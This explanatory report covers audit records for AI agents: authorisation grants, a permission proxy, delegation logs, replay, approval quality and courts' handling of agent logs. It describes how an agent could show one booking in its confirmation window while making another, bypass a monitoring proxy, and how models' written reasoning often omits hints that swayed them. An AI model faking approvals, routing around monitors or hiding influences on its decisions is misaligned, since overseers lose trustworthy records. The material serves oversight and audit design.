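A reviewer gets better evidence when a system outside the harness records the permission before the agent acts. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which became AIMS in September, uses OAuth 2.0 for this. OAuth is a common protocol for letting one program act for a user in another, such as a calendar app that reads flight bookings. For the seat on QF11, it would work as follows:

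1. The harness sends the customer to an authorization server.
2. The customer signs in there, reads what the agent is asking for and approves it. The server returns a code to the harness.
3. The harness proves the agent's identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token. The token carries the grant: it names the agent, the customer and the permitted actions, and it usually expires soon.
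4. The harness sends the token with the booking request. The airline's system checks that the token is valid and covers the request, and then books the seat or refuses.

The customer never gives the agent a password. The language model must not see the token either, for the same reason that it shouldn't hold the signing key.

The server's log now holds an approval that the harness didn't write. How much this proves depends on the wording of the grant. A grant of only `bookings.write` covers business class at any price. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe the permissions in the main standards for connecting agents as coarse-grained. A grant for one economy seat costing at most 2,000 would be much more useful, if the airline's system enforced both limits. Some payment systems are more exact. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments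 Protocol uses a hash to tie the user's signed authorisation to the contents of the transaction.

Zhou and Zhang point out that an approval may no longer be valid by the time a delayed action runs. If the customer withdraws consent at 10:05 and a queued booking goes through at 10:20, a record of the original approval is accurate but misleading. The airline's system should check the permission again when it makes the booking, and log the result.

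Sometimes no person approves an individual agent. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes that a platform hosting many agents sign the grants itself, after the service has decided once to trust the platform. The authorisation then comes from a policy, perhaps one set months earlier, and a log that named an employee instead would mislead the reviewer.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want the user to sign the permission personally. They propose one token that identifies the user, another that identifies the agent, and a delegation token that refers to both, for example by their hashes. The user signs the delegation token, which can also state limits and an expiry date. The travel agency could not then forge a customer's permission without the customer's key. But if the agency's own app held that key, the signature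 would prove little about whether the customer gave permission.

South and colleagues also propose letting users state limits in ordinary language, such as allowing access to one project's folders but not to its financial folders. A language model would turn this into a formal rule, which the user would review. If the model leaves out one financial folder and the user doesn't notice, the agent has valid permission to open a folder the user meant to protect.

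### A click in the agent's own window

Many agents pause before an important step and ask the user to confirm it. Under the AIMS rule, the agent must tie this confirmation to a grant from the authorization server before it proceeds, since the confirmation is not authorisation by itself. The agent's software controls the confirmation window, so it could display an economy seat and book a business-class one, or log a click that never happened. Alvarez's click in the email case was this kind of confirmation.

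Kasselman and colleagues suggest that the authorization server contact the user separately, for example through a notification on the user's phone. They concede that the existing protocol for this doesn't suit confirmations in the middle of a task. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends a further rule tying each approval to the exact arguments it covers, such as the flight, cabin and price.

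### Mandato and its claim of completeness

Racioppi would enforce permissions in a proxy between the agent and its tools. The company signs a mandate that specifies the agent, the person or organisation it acts for, the tools it may use, limits on the tools' arguments and how long the mandate is valid. Each permission is marked `auto`, `confirm` or `forbid`.

Suppose the mandate allows economy seats up to 1,000 automatically and up to 2,000 with confirmation. If the agent requests an economy seat at 1,850, the proxy holds the request and shows it to an employee with the clause that applies. If the agent requests business class, the proxy refuses because no clause covers it. The proxy also refuses if the mandate has expired or its signature is invalid.

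These decisions don't use a language model, so an auditor who has the mandate, the request and the state of any spending limits can repeat the calculation and should get the same answer. This shows whether the mandate allowed the booking, but not whether the booking was sensible.

The published formula permits a request whenever an `auto` clause fits, even if a `forbid` clause also fits. If the agency allowed cheap economy seats automatically but prohibited one airline, the proxy would still book a cheap economy seat with that airline. This is probably an error in the formula, because Racioppi says elsewhere that the proxy denies forbidden calls.

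Racioppi also states that an auditor can verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator. The argument is that every call must pass through the proxy because the tool servers accept connections only from it. But the log can't show that the servers were set up this way. The auditor would need the servers' settings for the whole period, which may come from the operator.

Even with the right settings, the claim holds only for calls that pass through the proxy. As with the email gateway, an agent with a browser might be able to go around it. An operator with the proxy's credentials could connect to the tool servers directly. Racioppi concedes that an operator could also suppress a record before the next anchor. The planned completeness test compares the log with the calls that the tool servers received, and an outside auditor would also need a record of those calls.

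### When agents delegate to other agents

For chains of agents like the one in the refund dispute, Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that all participants keep their own records and pass a shared trace number along with each request. They define four kinds of record:

- **Interaction records** hold requests, replies and approvals, including conversations between agents.
- **Action records** describe a call to a tool or service.
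- **Delegation records** show what permission one agent gave another.
- **Authorization transition records** show each change in permission, such as an approval or an expiry.

The services also log each request as they received it, whatever the agent reports. If the booking agency's agent had permission only for economy and the airline's log shows that the agent requested business class, that agent made the error. If its permission covered any cabin, the reviewer has to read the conversations to find out at which step the word "cheap" was left out.

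The draft's sample records show how an auditor might use the permission history. They are separate illustrations, but they share a trace number, so they can serve as an exercise:

| Time | Sample record |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | `agent-42` creates a calendar event, using permission to write to the calendar |
| 10:01 | `agent-42` gives `agent-sub-1` permission to send email |
| 10:02 | The user extends a permission from reading the calendar to reading and writing |

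If these records came from a single run, the agent would appear to have created the event two minutes before the user allowed it. It also passed on a permission to send email that none of the records shows it had. Mandato would block that step, because an agent can pass on only permissions it holds and can't change `confirm` to `auto` when it does so. The auditor couldn't be sure about the calendar event, because the 10:02 record has no field identifying the agent whose permission changed. A final version of the format should include that field.

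Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the parties collude. The shared trace number also lets services link a customer's activities, so Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using different identifiers for different services where nobody needs the link.

### Does the model's reasoning show why it acted?

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like an explanation of the decision. To test whether it does explain the decision, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model picks C with the hint and something else without it, the hint probably affected the answer. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

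Models often don't say when a hint has influenced their answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in a 2025 Anthropic study, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the disclosure rate was as low as 25% for some types of hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a rate below 20% in 2025 work on reasoning models.

Newer experiments count mentions in the reasoning separately from mentions in the final answer. The first three rows below come from *Lie to Me* (2026) and show models that almost never mentioned the hint in their answers. The last row comes from *Why Models Know But Don't Say*.

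| Model | Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Open-weight models, overall | 87.5% | 28.6% |

A company that keeps only the agent's final message would lose most of these mentions. But the percentages in the last row come from a keyword search, which can count hints the model mentioned only to dismiss. The grading method also matters. In *Lie to Me*, one method rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful and another rated 82.6%, with the largest disagreement over hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree with the user.

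*Lie to Me* found that models were less open about social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules. If a finance director writes that an accrual "should come in around $400,000", the remark may influence a business agent's estimate without appearing in its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that how such a cue reaches the model also matters, so results from exam questions may not carry over to an agent that reads emails and tool results.

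The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model could answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". In the paper's own tests, some reasoning left out important parts of a decision.

In another kind of experiment, researchers put an error into the model's reasoning and look at what it writes next. If the model still reaches the right answer, the answer didn't depend on that step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* found that task difficulty affects how much the reasoning matters.

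Written reasoning may still be useful despite these results, because a model that doesn't mention a hint may describe other real influences on its answer. No test measures faithfulness completely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that methods for improving faithfulness target particular proxies for it, and that gains on one measure may not carry over to another.

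Reasoning in a log is therefore evidence of what the model wrote, and a reviewer can use it to find claims to check. For example, the agent might have written that it raised the batch yield to 99.1% because the total left out a drum, which the reviewer can check against the weighing records. If the prompt also included a Friday shipping deadline, the deadline may have influenced the change even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

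### Why a rerun may give a different answer

A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A company can set the software to pick the most probable token every time, but the output can still vary. Servers process requests in groups of different sizes, which can change the order in which they add numbers. With floating-point numbers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference that small can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

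The outside world changes as well. A new flight search returns today's prices, so the reviewer should give the model the saved search results. The reviewer should also disconnect the live tools, or the rerun might book another seat.

A useful replay needs:

- the full input to each model call, including the system prompt and earlier tool results
- the original output
- the exact model version, the sampling settings and any random seed
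- the tool descriptions that the model received, in the version in use at the time
- the versions of the approval step and the policy that controlled the tools

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls for the model, tool and control versions so that an auditor can confirm that the company ran the system it had documented. The company could misreport these versions, so Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest attestation, in which evidence from the machine itself shows what software was running and how it was configured. For a hosted model, the vendor would have to provide this evidence.

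With these items, a reviewer can run the model many times and vary the input. Suppose the model chooses business class in 60 of 100 runs on the saved input, but in only 5 of 100 after the reviewer removes a sentence that calls the customer "a senior executive". That is good evidence that the sentence influences this model in this situation. It doesn't prove that the sentence caused the original booking, because the model sometimes chose business class without it. If the vendor has withdrawn the model, a test on its successor provides even weaker evidence about the original decision.

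### What an approval says about human oversight

A good approval record can show which account approved a request, when, and exactly what the request contained. It may also preserve what was on the approver's screen. A yes-or-no field shows much less. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) includes a flag for human involvement, but even an accurate flag doesn't show how carefully the person reviewed the request.

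Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that a log of confirmations is not evidence of that understanding or awareness. Similarly, an electronic signature under Part 11 can indicate that the signer reviewed a record, but not how well they understood it.

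More approvals don't necessarily improve oversight. South and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to "prompt fatigue", in which users grant permission without a proper review. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* suggests having people approve a defined batch of actions instead, as the firm's email policy allowed. People then have fewer requests to read, but a careless approval covers more actions.

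A reviewer can spot the worst cases from the timing of approvals. An employee who approves 200 bookings in five minutes spends 1.5 seconds on each, which is too little time to compare the cabin and price with the customer's request. A two-minute pause doesn't show that the employee checked the request, because they may have been on the phone. A company could learn more by occasionally inserting faulty requests, with the tools disconnected, and counting how many its employees reject. If an employee approved the business-class seat when the same screen showed that the customer had requested economy, the reviewer would still have to ask the employee why.

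## Would a court accept the record?

If the customer who wanted economy sues the travel agency, the agency will probably offer its AI agent's signed log as evidence. The judge first decides whether the log is admissible, that is, whether the jury may see it. The jury then decides how much of it to believe. The agency could get its log admitted and still lose if the jury trusts the airline's record more.

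A U.S. federal court first decides whether to admit the log under the Federal Rules of Evidence. The log has to be relevant, the agency has to authenticate it, and no other rule, such as the rule against hearsay, may exclude it.

### Authenticating the log

To authenticate a log, a party must offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the party claims. The table lists three ways to do this, along with the business-records exception, which deals with hearsay.

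| Rule | What the company has to show | What signed records contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(9) | The system that produced the log gives accurate results | Little, because a valid signature doesn't show that the harness recorded the right action |
| 902(13) | The same, through a qualified person's written certificate instead of a live witness | Little, for the same reason |
| 902(14) | A copy matches the original data, again through a certificate | A great deal, because matching hashes show that the copy is exact |
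| 803(6), business records | Someone with knowledge supplied the information at or near the time, and the business made and kept such records routinely | Some, because an outside anchor supports the timing |

Rule 902(14) is the easiest to meet. A technician hashes the log on the agency's server, hashes the copy for the court, and certifies that the two match. The match doesn't prove that the original was accurate. A company that uses either kind of certificate must notify the other side before trial and let it inspect the log.

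A certificate about accuracy has to explain how the system works. In *Magee v. Noe* (2023), a federal court in Mississippi declined to treat a UPS truck's movement data as self-authenticating because the certificates didn't address the system's accuracy. In 2025, however, a federal appeals court accepted Apple AirTag tracking data through a witness who didn't know how the device worked internally.

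Both cases appear in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review. It covers 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discuss the rule. The courts found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in 12 of them. The party offering the evidence used Rule 901(b)(9) in only two, and the most common alternative was testimony from a witness with knowledge.

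None of the 19 opinions concerned an AI agent's log. Only one, *United States v. Gogic* (October 2025), involved AI. Prosecutors offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages that AI had allegedly decrypted and organised. The court refused to admit them all in advance because the government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability" of the information. The essay's search covered only opinions that cite this rule, so a ruling on an agent's log could exist elsewhere.

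The essay criticises Rule 901(b)(9) for mixing the question of whether an item is genuine with that of whether the system behind it is reliable. While the rule stands, a company would be unwise to certify only that its log's signatures verify. It should also have an engineer ready to explain how the harness records actions and how the company tested it.

### Is an agent's log hearsay?

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. But the federal rules define a statement as an assertion by a person, so courts have generally held that purely machine-generated output is not hearsay.

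In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), for example, a federal appeals court held that a Google Earth image with a marker and coordinates wasn't hearsay, because the program had placed the marker automatically. A marker placed and labelled by a person would have been hearsay. The court treated possible errors by the program as a matter for authentication.

An agent's log mixes both kinds of material. Suppose the travel agency's log contains these entries:

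- **Tool output:** the airline's system returned flight QF11 at a price of 1,850. If software generated this without a person's input, it is probably not hearsay.
- **The customer's message:** "I told your office last week that I wanted economy." This is a person's assertion. If the customer offers it to prove the earlier conversation, it is hearsay, but the agency could use the customer's own words against the customer.
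- **An employee's note:** "Customer agreed to business class by phone." The business-records exception could cover the employee's part, but the agency also needs a basis for admitting what the customer said.
- **A sentence the model composed:** "The customer has confirmed business class." No person made this assertion, so the hearsay rule on its present wording probably doesn't exclude it.

The result is odd because the employee's note has to meet conditions that the model's sentence doesn't, even though only the employee can testify. If the model only repeated a person's words, a court should still ask whether those words are hearsay. The business-records exception also fits the model's sentence poorly because it requires information from "someone with knowledge".

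Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the federal courts' evidence rules committee, reasons in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. In the abstract of his forthcoming article, reproduced in Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Under Bellin's proposal, the model's sentence about business class would need an exception to be admitted.

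Until the law is clearer, a company should keep tool output, people's words and the model's text in separate, labelled entries. A judge could then admit the airline's reply without the model's account of it. In one of the 19 opinions, a federal court in New York made a similar distinction in 2021, suggesting that an algorithm's output would need an expert's report but the underlying data would not.

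### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The advisory committee proposed Rule 707 to stop parties from avoiding those requirements by offering an AI system's conclusion without an expert. The version published in August 2025 would apply the same requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that is offered without an expert but would count as expert testimony if a person gave it.

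The rule is not in force. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting. Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it. It would have to publish the new version for comment before adopting it. The essay on Rule 901(b)(9) gives December 2029 as the earliest date the rule could take effect. The rule may never take effect, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

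Most commenters thought the rule's wording too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) objected that the term machine-generated evidence, taken literally, includes an ordinary computer printout. The committee accepted the criticism, and the revised draft covers only products of "artificial intelligence".

Others called the rule premature. A witness in a hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026) searched the case law up to January and found no case in which a party tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association countered that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. A search of published opinions can't settle the disagreement, because many evidence rulings are never published.

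Some critics also feared that the rule would make it easier to use AI evidence without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the law professor Andrea Roth's reply that "the status quo already allows this". The revised draft ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

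An agent would fit the revised draft's definition of AI, but much of its log would fall outside the rule because it isn't expert opinion. An entry recording that the hospital's agent opened 40 charts at 10:14 is one example. The agent's conclusion that six of Dr. Lee's patients were overdue for a blood test might count as expert opinion. Under the draft committee note, a judge assessing such a conclusion would consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A hospital that had saved the input, the model version and test results would be in a better position than one with only a signed answer.

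### What if the other side calls the log a fake?

The customer might claim that the agency used AI to write a false log. Under the current rules, a knowledgeable employee's testimony would usually be enough to get the log before the jury. The committee is also working on a draft Rule 901(c), which would apply to any item, including text. A party alleging fabrication by generative AI would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

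The committee has not approved this draft either. In a survey of federal trial judges, only 15 of 931 respondents had seen a deepfake challenge. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested facts that could support a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held it.

An anchor would help the agency most here. If an outside firm received the log's hash on the day of the booking, the agency can't have invented the log after the customer complained.

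### The Post Office Horizon cases

British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, the people who ran Post Office branches, in cases that relied on records from Horizon, a faulty accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often demanded that the sub-postmaster cover it. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of those convicted, mostly for theft, fraud or false accounting, and other authorities prosecuted the rest.

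Before 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, in a 1999 Act. Courts then presumed, under common law, that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Sub-postmasters could rarely do so, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of faults, and the Post Office failed to disclose much of it.

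In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds more. From January to April 2025 the Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on the presumption, but the call did not itself change the law.

Signed records would have exposed some of Horizon's faults but not the most basic ones.

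| What went wrong | Would signatures have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| At one branch in 2015, the software recorded a single £8,000 transfer four times, creating a £24,000 shortfall | No. It would have signed four records, three of them false |
| Fujitsu staff could add transactions to a branch's accounts remotely, and some could appear to be the sub-postmaster's own | Yes, if each branch had its own key that Fujitsu couldn't use; no, if Fujitsu controlled the keys |
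| Fujitsu staff could change or delete stored data | Yes, if someone outside Fujitsu and the Post Office held an anchor from before the change |
| The Post Office didn't disclose known faults to defendants | No |

The useful evidence about the duplicated transfer would have been a count of the cash or a record from the other end. Valid signatures on all four entries might have hurt the sub-postmaster's case, because a prosecutor could have told the jury that the log had passed every cryptographic check. A company's agent could cause the same problem by retrying a payment after a timeout and recording it twice. Defendants therefore need access to error reports, software changes and outside records as well as the signed log.

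### What EU law presumes about seals and timestamps

The EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation creates legal presumptions for some kinds of signed data. These presumptions apply only to "qualified" services. EU member states supervise the providers of these services and publish lists of them.

- **Qualified timestamps:** the court presumes that the date and time are accurate and that the data has not changed since.
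- **Qualified electronic seals**, an organisation's equivalent of a personal signature: the court presumes that the data is intact and comes from the organisation named.
- **Qualified electronic ledgers**, added by a 2024 amendment: the court presumes that the entries are intact and in the correct chronological order.

An ordinary Ed25519 signature from a harness is not a qualified seal. A court can't reject it merely because it is electronic or unqualified, but the company has to prove the record's origin and integrity without the presumption a qualified seal would provide. A company that expects disputes in Europe can cheaply avoid part of that argument by getting a qualified timestamp on the latest record.

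None of these presumptions covers whether the content is true. If the Post Office had sealed the four £8,000 entries with a qualified seal, a court applying eIDAS would have presumed that they were intact and came from the Post Office. The sub-postmaster would still have been free to show that three of the transfers never happened.

### Losing logs after a dispute begins

U.S. federal courts require a company to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant data once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Suppose the travel agency deletes session logs after 90 days. The customer's lawyer writes to the agency on 1 June, nobody switches off the deletion, and the log of the booking is deleted on 20 June.

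Before imposing a sanction under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the court must consider whether the agency failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the log and whether another source can replace it. If the model provider still has the prompts and replies, the court may not need to impose any sanction. The agency should ask for them as soon as it receives the lawyer's letter, before the provider deletes its copies.

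If nothing can replace the log and the loss harms the customer's case, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm, such as letting the customer tell the jury about the deletion. The harshest sanctions require a finding that the agency intended to deprive the customer of the evidence. The court can then presume that the log was unfavourable to the agency, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or enter judgment against the agency. Deliberate destruction can also be a crime, as it is under section 1519 for federal investigations.

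Signed records make such losses easier to prove. If the chain contains a hash of the missing session log, the agency can't plausibly deny that the log existed. A company whose signed records contain only commitments should also suspend deletion of the salts and the original values. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed to bring or defend legal claims, so a customer's request wouldn't necessarily force the agency to delete the log.

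### Inspectors, auditors and judges

An FDA inspector can treat a missing audit trail as a violation without proving that any drug was defective. A financial auditor examines a year's controls, can ask for more evidence, and can decline to give an opinion if the company doesn't provide it. A court usually decides one dispute on the evidence the parties bring, and it must still rule if the log is incomplete.

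A court resolves the uncertainty through the burden of proof. In most civil cases, the person suing has to show that their account is more likely true than not. If the customer claims that the agent ignored a request for economy and the evidence is evenly balanced, the customer loses, although an auditor applying the rules of Zhao and colleagues would call the claim undecidable. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so gaps in a log should help the defendant. In the Horizon cases, the presumption that the computer worked properly removed much of that protection.
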